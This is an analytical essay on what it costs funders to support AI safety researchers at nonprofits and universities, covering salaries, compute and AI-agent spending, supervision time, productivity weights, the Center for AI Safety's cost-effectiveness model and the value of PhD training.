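Forethought's expansion plan adds $1.0 million and 3.09 FTE to its smaller plan, or about $324,000 for each extra person, compared with an average of $317,000. Both budgets are rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the marginal figure could be anywhere from about $290,000 to $360,000. The extra money also pays for activities such as fellowships and events. Still, these figures give no sign that growth lowers Forethought's cost per staff member.

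The size of a funding appeal is a poor guide to marginal cost, because an appeal can include money for existing plans. Forethought asked for $3.9 million, of which $2.4 million was to keep its baseline plan going until June 2027 and $1.5 million was to pay for expansion over eighteen months. It expected to hire at least three researchers, so dividing the full appeal by three would overstate the cost per hire at $1.3 million.

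An extra dollar can matter much more at a nonprofit close to running out of money. Apart had funding only until June 2025 and asked for at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months. That amount would cover two staff members for a year at $119,000 each, but without it Apart might have lost all eight of its staff. But if another donor would have provided the money, the grant would have changed very little.

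### The 2026 funding boom

Coefficient Giving has sharply increased the money available for these salaries. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure is lower than the $409 million in Manifund's digest, probably because it leaves out policy grants.

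Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to consider spending more per person and asks how they could use larger budgets, including for computing and for higher salaries to attract the best candidates. A nonprofit's current budget may therefore understate what its next researcher will cost.

Redwood's two-year grant of more than $70 million comes to at least $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Redwood spent all $35 million on METR-type researchers, it could pay for about 58 at a time. Every $10 million a year spent on computing would mean 16 fewer researchers. Redwood hasn't published a hiring target, so it isn't possible to work out a cost per head.

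Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is getting $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity. It lists a $22.7 million general support grant for October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of that total, so it looks like one year's funding. Again, there is no published headcount to divide it by.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is to Resolution, for up to $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Part of the guaranteed money is for grants to other organizations, and Resolution hasn't said how many years the grant should last.

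Resolution's $108 million doesn't give a useful estimate of what a researcher costs, especially since Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI systems that automate parts of the research. In its launch announcement, it set a target of 40 to 80 FTE within two years. The money would come to $1.35 million per person per year if it supported 40 people for two years, or about $340,000 if it supported 80 people for four years.

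The boom is likely to raise pay as well as the number of researchers. When METR raised its pay range in spring 2026, the midpoint went up by about $44,000. If all 25 technical staff got that much, the raises would cost $1.1 million a year, nearly enough for two more researchers at $607,000 each. The raises could still be worth the money if they stopped two researchers from leaving for AI companies.

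Higher pay does less for the field when safety nonprofits bid against each other. Resolution admits that it may be contributing to a shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other new organizations for the same people. Its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an existing alignment nonprofit. A funder who pays $607,000 for someone who would otherwise have done similar work at another nonprofit adds less than a full researcher-year to the field. The net gain is whatever that person does better in the new job, plus the work of any replacement the old employer hires.

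## How much do computing and AI use add per researcher?

Computing can add almost nothing to the cost of a researcher-year or nearly double it. Subscriptions to two AI coding assistants cost about $2,400 a year. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A year at that rate would cost about $552,000, compared with the $607,000 that a METR-type researcher costs before computing.

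Researchers have two computing costs. They need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, for their experiments. They also use companies' AI models as assistants to write code, start experiments and analyze results, and companies usually charge for this by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. Resolution expects to pay for both, including GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments but not for large training runs.

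The mix of GPU time and tokens depends on the research. Interpretability requires access to a model's internal workings, so researchers usually run a downloadable model on GPUs. Researchers testing how a company's model behaves may need few GPUs but a lot of tokens, since each test is a paid use of the model.

### What graphics processors cost

At an assumed $3 an hour, renting one H100 all year would cost $26,280, and renting a server with eight would cost $210,240. Prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract.

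Budgets based on the experiments in a finished paper are usually too low, because researchers also pay for failed and preliminary runs. AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. According to media reports summarized by Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving customers or training its main models.

Few safety nonprofits publish what they spend on computing per researcher, and the grants they receive give only a rough idea. Epoch AI's $600,000 computing grant would rent about 23 H100s for a year, or pay for one researcher's AI use for thirteen months at OpenAI's October rate. If Resolution spent all $52 million of its conditional money on computing, that would be $650,000 per person per year for 40 people over two years, or $162,500 for 80 people over four. Some of that money will probably go to salaries, but the guaranteed part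 of the grant can also pay for computing.

University researchers have more ways to get computing without paying for it. Princeton's cluster of 300 H100s, for example, would cost $7.9 million a year to rent. If 100 researchers shared it equally, each would have three GPUs, worth about $79,000 a year, and little or none of that might appear in their grants. Researchers without a good cluster can apply for free computing time from the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that began as a pilot in 2024, but they have to write an application and wait for a decision. Shared clusters can also have long queues, especially before conference deadlines.

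### Renting, buying and overhead

Universities normally charge overhead on cloud computing. At MIT, $10,000 of it would cost a National Science Foundation grant $16,200 and a Coefficient Giving grant $11,000. A nonprofit would pay little more than $10,000, because a larger cloud bill creates hardly any extra work for its operations staff.

Buying a server can be much cheaper for a university than renting GPUs, since federal overhead doesn't apply to equipment. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $300,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $75,000 a year. Renting the same GPUs around the clock would cost $210,240 a year, or $340,589 with MIT's federal overhead. On a federal grant, buying is cheaper if the lab keeps the GPUs busy more than 22% of the time. On a foundation grant with 10% overhead on everything, the threshold is 36%.

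These thresholds leave out electricity and repairs. A university may pay for electricity out of overhead, but a nonprofit has to pay for it directly or rent space in a data center. The thresholds also assume the lab keeps the server for four years, which is a long time in AI. If the lab replaced it after two, both thresholds would double.

Some campus clusters are free to users, and others charge by the hour. Universities generally add overhead to hourly charges, as they do to cloud bills. Credits from an AI company cost the grant nothing, but they typically work only for that company's models.

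### OpenAI's $2,400 a day

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) at $2,400 a day in October. The $552,000 annual figure assumes 230 working days, or 46 five-day weeks. It would be $624,000 with 260 working days, or $876,000 if agent use were the same every day of the year.

This is what an outside customer would pay at list prices, and OpenAI's own cost is probably much lower. OpenAI pays for chips, electricity and maintenance, while the list price also helps cover model development and any profit. If running the models costs 40% of the list price, for example, a year of the median researcher's use costs OpenAI $221,000. Fortune (2026) described an earlier figure of $600 a day as computing costs, but OpenAI had calculated it at list prices.

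The list price is a better guide to what OpenAI gives up when its computers are at full capacity, because researchers are using tokens it could have sold. The computers may well be at full capacity some of the time. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists computing as one of the limits on the company's research.

The October rate is also far above the median researcher's average for 2026. In late March the median was $14 a day, according to the investor Tunguz, and in mid-August it was a little over $600. If use grew steadily between those dates and October, then stopped growing, the total for 2026 would be roughly $180,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a similar trend to recent use. Another twelve doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day, so growth will have to slow well before then.

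Use also varies widely within OpenAI. The 90th percentile in August was more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.6 million over 230 days. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the median may not be typical of someone who runs experiments all day.

### Is it worth paying that much?

A METR-type researcher costs about $2,640 per working day, excluding computing. Spending another $2,400 a day on AI would make sense only if it nearly doubled the researcher's output, or if the funder couldn't find more good researchers to hire.

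*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but running time doesn't measure useful output. Without help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

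In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that means a team of ten would do without four people for those three months, the saving for METR-type researchers would be about $405,000 a year for each of the six who remained. That is less than the $552,000 list price, so the trade would be worthwhile only with a discount of at least 27%.

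In a group of MIT students, the same trade would free up only about $55,000 for each remaining student. A professor who could spend $552,000 on one student's AI use would probably do better to hire several more students, provided someone could supervise them. These figures depend heavily on one hypothetical question, but a large AI bill is harder to justify when staff are cheaper.

Outside researchers can also get a lot of AI use for much less than the list price. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two subscriptions that cost $200 a month in total. That is about a twentieth of the OpenAI median, and he describes himself as a moderately heavy user. Enterprise customers pay list prices, however, so a nonprofit that needs a business contract may not get the same discount as a student with a personal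 subscription.

A subscription to an AI coding assistant is enough for some research groups. Roots of Progress Institute's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes a new lab that studies AI and politics and gives each fellow a subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code. The lab's founder was very pleased with its first two months. Safety researchers who run large experiments would probably hit the usage limits sooner.

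*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. On that trend, AI work that cost $552,000 at October 2026 prices would cost between $55,000 and $110,000 a year later. But researchers may switch to better models and use them more, as OpenAI's researchers have, so a funder's bill may not shrink.

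Spending on computing and AI use can rise together, because a researcher whose agents can prepare ten experiments overnight will soon want more GPUs to run them. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, when they were also using agents more, although the company also had more computing available.

### The same computing budget for a student and a nonprofit researcher

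In the table, an MIT student and a METR-type researcher have equal computing budgets. The student's cost includes 10% overhead on all expenses, as on a Coefficient Giving grant. The nonprofit's other costs stay the same.

| Computing budget per person | MIT student | Nonprofit researcher | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $91,347 | $607,000 | 6.6 |
| $10,000 | $102,347 | $617,000 | 6.0 |
| $100,000 | $201,347 | $707,000 | 3.5 |
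| $552,000 | $698,547 | $1,159,000 | 1.7 |

The $10,000 budget would pay for $2,400 of AI subscriptions and about 2,500 hours on one H100. With $100,000, a researcher could spend $25,000 on AI use and run almost three H100s all year with the rest. The highest budget matches the median AI use at OpenAI but includes nothing for GPUs.

With no computing budget, $10 million would support about 109 students or 16 nonprofit researchers for a year. With the highest computing budget, it would support 14 students or 8 nonprofit researchers. On a federal grant, MIT's overhead would raise the cost of a student with the highest computing budget to about $1,010,000, only 13% less than a nonprofit researcher at that level.

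Adding computing reduces the ratio of the nonprofit researcher's cost to the student's much more than it reduces the difference in dollars. Choosing the student saves about $516,000 with no computing and $460,000 at the highest level. Without computing, the nonprofit researcher would have to produce more than six times as much as the student to be equally good value. At the highest level, the nonprofit researcher would have to produce 66% more. Computing at that level accounts for most of the student's cost and nearly half of the nonprofit researcher's, so the funder should care more about how well each would use it.

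Equal budgets are a useful test but not very realistic. Few professors would let a new student spend $552,000 a year, and a student who did might spend much of it on badly designed experiments. At $10,000, a more plausible budget for many students, computing barely affects the comparison.

### Are cheap researchers without computing a saving?

The amount depends on the project. A student working on theory, or on models small enough for a desktop GPU, may need only a few thousand dollars of computing. In that case, the funder pays the low price without losing much research.

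For other projects, spending too little on computing can waste money. Suppose a student gets half as much done because they spend weeks waiting for a shared cluster. The foundation still pays $91,347 for the year. Another $30,000 of computing, or $33,000 with overhead, would raise the cost by 36% and double the output.

For the nonprofit researcher, $30,000 of computing adds 5% to the cost, so it is worth buying if it raises output by more than 5%. Nonprofits with very well-paid staff should therefore rarely make them wait for GPUs. University groups have more reason to be careful about this spending, because the same $30,000 would cover about a third of the cost of another student.

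A student without enough computing may also change the project, for example by studying a small model instead of a large one or analyzing other people's published results. Some of that research is valuable, but a funder who wanted to know whether a safeguard works on a large model may learn only whether it works on a small one.

Before adding money for computing to a student's grant, a funder should ask the professor how many GPUs the student can already use and how long the student waits for them. If the university has plenty, the extra money may replace computing that the student would have had for free. If the student waits weeks for GPUs before deadlines, computing is probably a better use of the next $30,000 than covering part of the cost of another student.

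## How do supervision time and seniority change the comparison?

A year of an MIT PhD student costs a foundation about 15% as much as a year of a researcher at a nonprofit like METR. But the student also takes up a professor's time, spends part of the PhD on courses and has less experience. When supervision and courses are included, the student is better value if a year of the student's research is worth more than about 19% of a year of the senior researcher's. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model assumed it was worth 10%. Estimates from studies that count papers in biology labs range from about 13% to 100%, depending on which papers they count and whom they compare.

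### The formula

A senior-equivalent year is as much research as one senior researcher would do in a year of nothing but research. Its cost is:

*(own cost + supervision share × supervisor's cost) ÷ (share of the year spent on research × seniority weight)*

The supervision share is the fraction of a supervisor's year spent supervising one researcher. The seniority weight is the number of senior years a funder would trade for one year of this researcher's work, so a weight of 0.25 means four such years are worth one senior year.

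The table applies the formula to three people, excluding computing costs. The university costs follow Coefficient Giving's terms, with 10% overhead. The professor is a full professor on the median salary, and the nonprofit supervisor is at the top of METR's pay range. The supervision and research shares are assumptions. The student's 80% research share assumes that courses take up half of the first two years and that the next three are spent entirely on research.

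| | MIT student | MIT postdoc | Nonprofit researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | $91,347 | $111,936 | $607,000 |
| Supervisor's cost for a year | $380,476 | $380,476 | $718,000 |
| Supervision share | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Own cost plus supervision | $110,371 | $130,960 | $642,900 |
| Share of the year spent on research | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of a full year of research | $137,964 | $145,511 | $714,333 |
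| Break-even seniority weight | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 |

The break-even weight is 0.19, which is the student's $137,964 divided by the nonprofit researcher's $714,333. At that weight, the two cost the same per senior-equivalent year. A student costs $276,000 per senior-equivalent year at a weight of 0.5, much less than the nonprofit researcher, and $1.4 million at a weight of 0.1.

A full year of research costs only 5% more from the postdoc than from the student. The difference is small because the postdoc takes no courses. If supervising the postdoc takes 3% of a professor's year instead of 5%, the two cost the same. So on a foundation grant, the postdoc is better value unless the student is almost as good. On a federal grant, where overhead is much higher for postdocs, the postdoc's work has to be 21% more valuable than the student's to justify the cost.

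Some changes to the assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change | Student's break-even weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Student close to finishing, with 90% of the year on research | 0.17 |
| Professor spends 10% of the year on the student | 0.23 |
| First-year student with half the year on courses | 0.31 |
| $100,000 of computing for each person | 0.33 |
| Comparison with a nonprofit researcher who costs $270,000 | 0.44 |
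| $552,000 of computing for each person | 0.68 |

Supervision has a fairly small effect. Even if the student took up a fifth of the professor's year, the break-even weight would rise only to 0.29. Computing has a much larger effect, because a student who uses as much of it as a senior researcher has to make nearly as good use of it to break even. The choice of nonprofit also matters a lot. If researchers at METR and FAR.AI are equally good, a student whose work is worth 30% of a researcher's is good value compared with METR's salaries but poor value compared with FAR.AI's.

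In the formula, five students with a weight of 0.2 each can replace one senior researcher. This assumption is reasonable for work that divides easily, such as running many tests on many models, but much less so when the project depends on one person having a good idea.

Nonprofits supervise junior staff too, though they rarely publish how many researchers each manager has. A manager who spends half the year supervising ten researchers uses 5% of a year on each, as in the first table. If the manager instead spends that time on five juniors who need more help, each takes 10%. Someone at the bottom of METR's pay range costs about $496,000, and adding 10% of a manager's $718,000 cost brings that to $567,800. At 90% research, the break-even weight is 0.88. A nonprofit that pays juniors this much saves very little by hiring them, unless they are nearly as good as its senior staff or soon will be.

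### How much of a supervisor's time does a student use?

*Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports on a survey by the journal Nature in which 48% of PhD students in the United States spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor, 44% spent one to three hours, and 8% spent more than three. If students in the three groups typically spent half an hour, two hours and four hours, the average is about 1.4 hours a week, or about 66 hours over 46 weeks.

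British supervisors give a similar figure. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities* (2021), a student gets about 60 hours a year from the main supervisor and 25 from a second one. The total is about 4% of a 2,080-hour working year, so the 5% in the table leaves a little room for work that students don't see, such as writing references. Both surveys cover many fields, and a professor in a fast-moving area of AI may spend more time on each student, or less if they have a large group.

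Cutting supervision further may not save money. In the Nature survey, 72% of the American students with less than an hour of supervision a week were satisfied with their PhD, compared with 81% of those with more. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says most people need at least an hour every other week, which is about 1% of a supervisor's year.

Professors also delegate supervision. Gleave writes that in many well-run labs, new students work closely with a postdoc or an older student before they work independently. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists mentoring graduate students and writing grants among the benefits of a postdoc to a professor. Spending two hours a week on a new student costs about $5,000 a year if a postdoc does it and about $17,000 if the professor does. The student may get more attention from a postdoc, but the postdoc loses 4% of a year of research.

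Contact hours leave out the time a professor spends raising and managing the group's money. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US government agencies and research institutions, has surveyed faculty about this several times. More than 13,000 lead researchers answered in 2012, according to Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing*. They spent 42% of the time they gave to federal projects on administration, and applying for grants was the largest single task. In 2018 the share was 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to slides from the National Academies.

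Twelve hours a week is 552 hours over 46 weeks. For a group of six, that comes to 92 hours each, more than the students get in meetings. Charging all of it to the students and postdocs would nearly double the supervision share and raise the student's break-even weight to about 0.23. That probably overstates their share, since a professor without a group would still apply for grants. A foundation can also reduce its own paperwork, but it can't do much about the rest because, as the AAU reports, the burden comes from many requirements by many agencies rather than a few very demanding tasks.

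Administration also raises the cost of professors' own research. A full year of the median full professor's time costs $380,476 on a foundation's terms. If paperwork takes 44.3% of the research time a grant buys, a full year of actual research costs $683,000, close to the $714,333 for the nonprofit researcher. Foundation-funded projects probably lose less time than that, so the professor is likely to be somewhat cheaper than the nonprofit researcher.

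A professor's salary may still be the wrong measure of what supervision is worth. If very few professors can supervise AI safety research well, an extra student takes time that would have gone to another safety student or to the professor's own work, and the better measure is the value of what the field loses. People who replied to Gleave's essay disagreed about how scarce supervisors are. One worried that the academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry. Another pointed out that MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, kept finding good mentors who would give half an hour a week. Someone else replied that MATS mentoring lasts only a limited time, whereas good research judgment probably often takes several years of mentoring to develop. Still, some of those mentors could presumably take on part of a professor's supervision.

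### How much do students and postdocs produce?

The best data on the seniority weight are paper counts from biology and medicine. Papers per calendar year already reflect the time students lose to courses, so the fair comparison uses costs that include supervision but are not divided by the share of time spent on research. On that basis, a student costs 17% as much as a nonprofit researcher, and a postdoc costs 20% as much.

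In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked British life scientists how many people worked in their groups and counted the papers that 398 group leaders had published over five years. On average, a leader with no group would have published 10.1 papers, and each additional member was associated with 1.9 more, or 19% of the leader's contribution.

Postdocs seem to add more papers than students. Cook and colleagues' estimates imply that, in a group of average size, one more student adds roughly 1.3 papers over five years and one more postdoc adds 2.7, or 13% and 27% of the leader's 10.1 papers. The student would therefore fall just short of the 17% needed, while the postdoc would exceed the 20% needed. However, the difference between students and postdocs narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also smaller for papers on which the leader was first or last author,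 which are the ones the group is most likely to have led.

The comparison is also quite generous to the leaders. Their papers had an average of 9.3 authors, many of whom were probably in other groups. Good leaders also attract more students, so some of the 1.9 papers per member may be due to the leader. But the leaders produced these papers while teaching, which nonprofit researchers don't have to do.

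Cook and colleagues conclude that funders would get more papers by funding more leaders with small groups, unless a group member costs less than 20% as much as a leader. An MIT student costs 24% as much as the median full professor and 15% as much as a METR-type researcher. By that rule, a foundation should prefer another professor to a larger group, but prefer more students to another METR-type researcher, assuming that researcher is about as productive as a professor. However, a foundation can rarely create another professorship on its own, and hiring more professors would probably lower their average quality.

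Studies of a single strong department also favor postdocs, but not for the most important papers. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) used staff lists from MIT's biology department for 1966 to 2000. According to a summary in *The costs and benefits of a modified biomedical science workforce* (Schaller, 2021), each additional student was associated with 0.14 more papers a year and each additional postdoc with 0.34. The increase for a postdoc was 2.4 times as large as for a student, while only 5% to 21% more would be needed to justify the higher cost.

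But Conti and Liu also looked at papers in Science, Nature and Cell, which they treated as breakthroughs. Students contributed as much to these as postdocs with their own fellowships did, and postdocs without fellowships made no measurable difference. In Howie's *Who to Hire?*, a lab supplier's article about the study, Liu suggests this may be because students are better placed to take on long, risky projects. A funder who wants a few important results should therefore be wary of weights based on all papers.

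The two studies found different effects of group size. In the British data, the number of papers rose linearly as groups grew, with no sign that leaders ran out of time to supervise. At MIT, each additional member added fewer papers than the last, and beyond 25 people, larger labs published fewer papers, according to Howie. Both findings could be right, because most of the British groups had fewer than ten people. A professor with five students can probably take a sixth without much harm, but once a professor has twenty, their remaining time matters more than the supervision share.

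#### Staff scientists

Schaller directly compares the costs and output of people who held NIH awards. The table divides his 2020 costs by his estimates of papers per year. The student's cost includes tuition.

| | Cost per year | Papers per year | Cost per paper | Cost per first-author paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | $52,055 | 1.37 | $38,000 | $59,000 |
| Postdoc | $64,194 | 1.57 | $41,000 | $72,000 |
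| Staff scientist | $102,034 | 3.02 | $34,000 | $115,000 |

By total papers, the staff scientist is slightly cheaper than the others and the student has a weight of 0.45. By first-author papers, the student costs about half as much as the staff scientist and has a weight of 1. Neither measure is quite fair, because a staff scientist who helps with many projects appears in the middle of the author list, where large and small contributions are hard to tell apart, and first-author papers leave out that help.

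Schaller's comparison also calls for caution because few staff scientists had these awards, so he estimated their total papers from those of advanced postdocs moving towards faculty jobs. All the award holders were also probably better than average. He cites studies of more typical students and postdocs that found fewer papers, about one a year, which makes the staff scientist look better by comparison.

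Both weights are far above the break-even, but the staff scientist in this comparison earned $78,681, while METR's midpoint is $394,000. If a student publishes 1.37 papers a year, a METR-type researcher is better value only if a year of their work is worth more than eight such papers. Counting papers isn't enough to determine this. Few people publish that much good work alone, but one evaluation that changes how an AI company releases a model could easily be worth more than eight ordinary papers.

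A student's weight also changes a lot during the PhD. A study that Schaller cites found that students at the California Institute of Technology published very little at first and peaked at 1.1 to 1.25 papers a year around the time they defended their thesis. The break-even weight falls from 0.31 in the first year to 0.17 near the end, so late-stage students are better value both because they publish more and because they need a lower weight to break even.

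#### Cost per hour

Paula Stephan, an economist who studies scientific careers, compares hourly costs instead. In *Economics of Postdoctoral Position* (2021), a biomedical postdoc on the NIH scale earns $53,760 for about 2,650 hours of work a year, or $20 an hour. A staff scientist costs $30 to $40 an hour before benefits, and a graduate student can cost as much as $33. She concludes that on many campuses a postdoc costs between half and two-thirds as much as either, and is more skilled than the graduate student.

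She counts only 1,200 to 1,500 hours a year for a student, which looks more like paid hours than total hours. The same calculation for MIT in 2026–27, before overhead, gives $55 an hour for a student who works 1,500 hours and $41 for a postdoc who works 2,500 (her figure for mathematics and computer science). If the student works 47 hours a week, the British average, the cost falls to $34 an hour, less than the postdoc's. When the thesis is the funded project, total hours are the better measure, so the postdoc's advantage has to come from skill.

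All these data are from before 2022, and AI agents may have changed the weights since. Students with good agents can do work that once needed an experienced engineer. But a senior researcher can now give an agent many of the tasks that used to go to a new student, and the agent takes less time to supervise. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The second would lower the weight of first-year students in particular.

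### The Center for AI Safety's model

The best-known attempt to quantify these effects for AI safety comes from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In 2023 it published cost-effectiveness models of programs that train or recruit safety researchers. For comparison, it included paying a talented scientist for one year or a talented PhD student for five. By the center's estimate, paying the scientist was almost five times as cost-effective as paying the student.

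The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 50 weeks of 40 hours each, worked now by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for machine learning. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making machine learning models resist inputs designed to fool them. Better or more relevant work counts for more, and later work counts for less.

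The scientist and the student are both ten times as able as the average. The funding moves both from topics with little relevance to safety to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model. The Center considered that ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Each year of work is therefore multiplied by 100:

| | Scientist | PhD student |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500,000 for one year | $250,000 for five years |
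| Weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted years | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Per $1 million | 200 | 200 |
| Published total, after timing and productivity | 84 | 8.7 |
| Published total per $1 million | 170 | 35 |

A student costs a tenth as much per year as the scientist and counts for a tenth as much, so on price and weight alone, $1 million buys the same amount of research from either. The gap between 170 and 35 comes entirely from the assumptions about timing and productivity.

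The model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay. On average over the funding period, the scientist's one year of work keeps 90% of its value and the student's five years keep 60%. But a funder could avoid this difference by paying five students for one year each. That would raise the student's result from 35 to about 52 per $1 million, making the scientist about three times as cost-effective as the student instead of five times.

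The model assumes that students midway through a PhD are about half as productive as they will be at their peak. Combined with the weight of 0.1, this means that 20 such students equal one scientist. The two assumptions together would reduce the student's 50 to 15, but the published figure is 8.7. When a reader asked about this, one of the model's developers gave a rough calculation of 12.5 and said the result was 8.4 with more accurate numbers. Lower productivity early in the PhD may account for some of the difference. Without the discount for delay, the published totals imply that a student-year is worth only about 3% of a scientist-year.

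The Center described its inputs as first guesses, many of them made after a moment's thought and then adjusted to be consistent with each other. It also tested a gap between scientists and other researchers about three times wider or narrower, which would put the student's weight between 0.03 and 0.32. The break-even weight of 0.19 is well inside that range.

Readers challenged several of the inputs. One asked what the weights for different kinds of researcher were based on. The reply was that becoming a scientist is very selective and the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. But citations build up over a career, so an older researcher would have more than a younger one even if they did equally good work each year. Another reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to one. This discrepancy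 matters less for this comparison because the multiplier is the same for the scientist and the student.

A bigger problem is that the model gives professors a weight of 10 but doesn't count the time they spend supervising. If a student takes up 5% of a professor's year, then by the model's weights the student uses half a scientist-year of supervision and produces at most a tenth of a scientist-year of research. Professors would have little reason to supervise students if that were true, so much of a professor's weight probably comes from their students' work, in which case the model partly counts the same research twice.

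At 2026 prices, the student costs 15% as much as the scientist rather than 10%, so the student's lower price no longer fully offsets the Center's weight of 0.1. With that weight, a scientist-equivalent year costs $913,000 from an MIT student and $607,000 from a METR-type researcher, before supervision and courses. If the rest of the model stays the same, $1 million buys 138 quality-adjusted years from the researcher and 19 from the student. The gap grows from five times to seven, and the student's weight would have to be 0.73 to close it.

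That 0.73 is much higher than the formula's 0.19, although the costs are nearly the same. The discount for delay and the extra reductions in student productivity account for almost all of the difference. Anyone who thinks a weight should already include a student's career stage, and who is comparing one student year with one scientist year, should use 0.19.

### What is the training worth?

In its comparison, the Center counts the benefits of funding a student only while the funding lasts. But a PhD also trains students, and some of them go on to lead research.

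Gleave argues that PhDs are undervalued in AI safety. He says the field is short of research leads, meaning people who come up with ideas, pick the good ones and decide what to do with the results. Learning to do this takes a lot of practice. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell in a meeting whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week learns much faster than someone working alone. PhD students also get several years of funding and considerable freedom to choose their topics.

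He thinks the alternatives are usually worse for this purpose. Engineers at companies and nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas, and safety nonprofits often have junior staff who may not be able to mentor well. Independent researchers have freedom but no mentor. He doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD, and he says engineers on a good team learn more quickly how to run experiments. He concedes that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety.

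Some readers strongly disagreed with Gleave's essay. One argued that many PhD programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working for a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed about avoiding such supervisors but thought that even an ordinary PhD teaches habits that are often missing from safety research by people without one, such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating experiments. Other readers expected AI companies to train many more safety researchers than universities will. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, and at least some of these hires get regular mentoring.

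A junior researcher at a nonprofit is learning too, so a funder should credit the student only with the additional training that a PhD provides. If Gleave is right about nonprofits, that difference is large for future research leads and perhaps negative for engineers.

#### Ten years or three

Most of the disagreement is about how soon AI will transform the world. A PhD takes about five years, so Gleave accepts that it looks unattractive for anyone who expects the transformation within that time. If it is ten years away, a new research lead would have about five years to contribute after the PhD.

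As a rough calculation, suppose a student has a weight of 0.1 during the PhD, about half of what is needed to break even. Over five years, with 80% of the time spent on research, the shortfall is 0.37 senior-equivalent years, which the training has to make up for. Someone will have to pay the graduate's salary later, so only the value above that salary counts. Suppose the PhD creates a 30% chance of a research lead whom the field wouldn't otherwise have had, and a lead is worth 1.5 senior researchers but costs the same as one. The expected gain is then 0.15 senior-equivalent years for each year after graduation.

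On these assumptions, the training makes up the shortfall two and a half years after graduation, or seven and a half years after the PhD begins. With ten years left, the student's effective weight rises from 0.1 to 0.29, well above the break-even weight. With three years left, the training adds nothing because the student won't have graduated by then. The break-even weight also rises, to 0.23, because courses take up a larger share of the three years. The 30% and the 1.5 are guesses. If the chance of producing a lead were half as large, making up the shortfall would take five years after graduation instead of two and a half.

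A research lead who joins an AI company's safety team could be worth more to a foundation than this, since the company pays the salary, but one who works on making models more capable has zero or negative value to the foundation.

One reply to Gleave objected to treating the timeline as a fixed number of years. Someone who thinks AI will probably transform the world within ten years should also expect that it could happen next year, and so may prefer research that starts now. That is true, but the transformation could also come much later. If it has a constant chance of happening each year, and a 50% chance of happening within ten years, there is a 29% chance that it happens before a five-year PhD ends, but the average time left after graduation is still about ten years because in some cases it takes decades. If there is instead a 50% chance that it happens within three years, the average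 time left after graduation is only 1.4 years, too little to make up the shortfall.

A PhD also delays useful research less than the objection suggests. PhD students do most of their research before they graduate, so a student whose thesis is on AI safety contributes by the second or third year, if not earlier. The objection is much stronger for someone who plans to study an unrelated subject before moving into safety. Another commenter on Gleave's essay pointed out that research needn't be useful on every timeline. If a PhD made someone's later research three times as good, it could be worth doing that research for half as long. The same commenter still thought that people motivated by the risks of AI generally shouldn't do PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

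A funder who expects very short timelines can still fund students who are close to graduating. A student with a year or two left can be leading research by 2028 or 2029, while one who starts in autumn 2027 probably won't graduate until 2032.

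## Who pays the costs that do not appear in the grant?

For an MIT PhD student on a Coefficient Giving grant, MIT itself contributes between nothing and $89,000 a year, depending mostly on whether tuition is a real cost. The student also gives up perhaps $73,000 a year in pay. A nonprofit's donors pay for nearly everything in its budget, but its researchers may give up much more pay than the student, possibly $300,000 a year each.

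### What universities spend on their own research

American universities spent $117.7 billion on research in fiscal year 2024. They paid $30.2 billion (26%) of this themselves, and the federal government paid 55%. These figures are from *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, which reports an annual survey by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics office.

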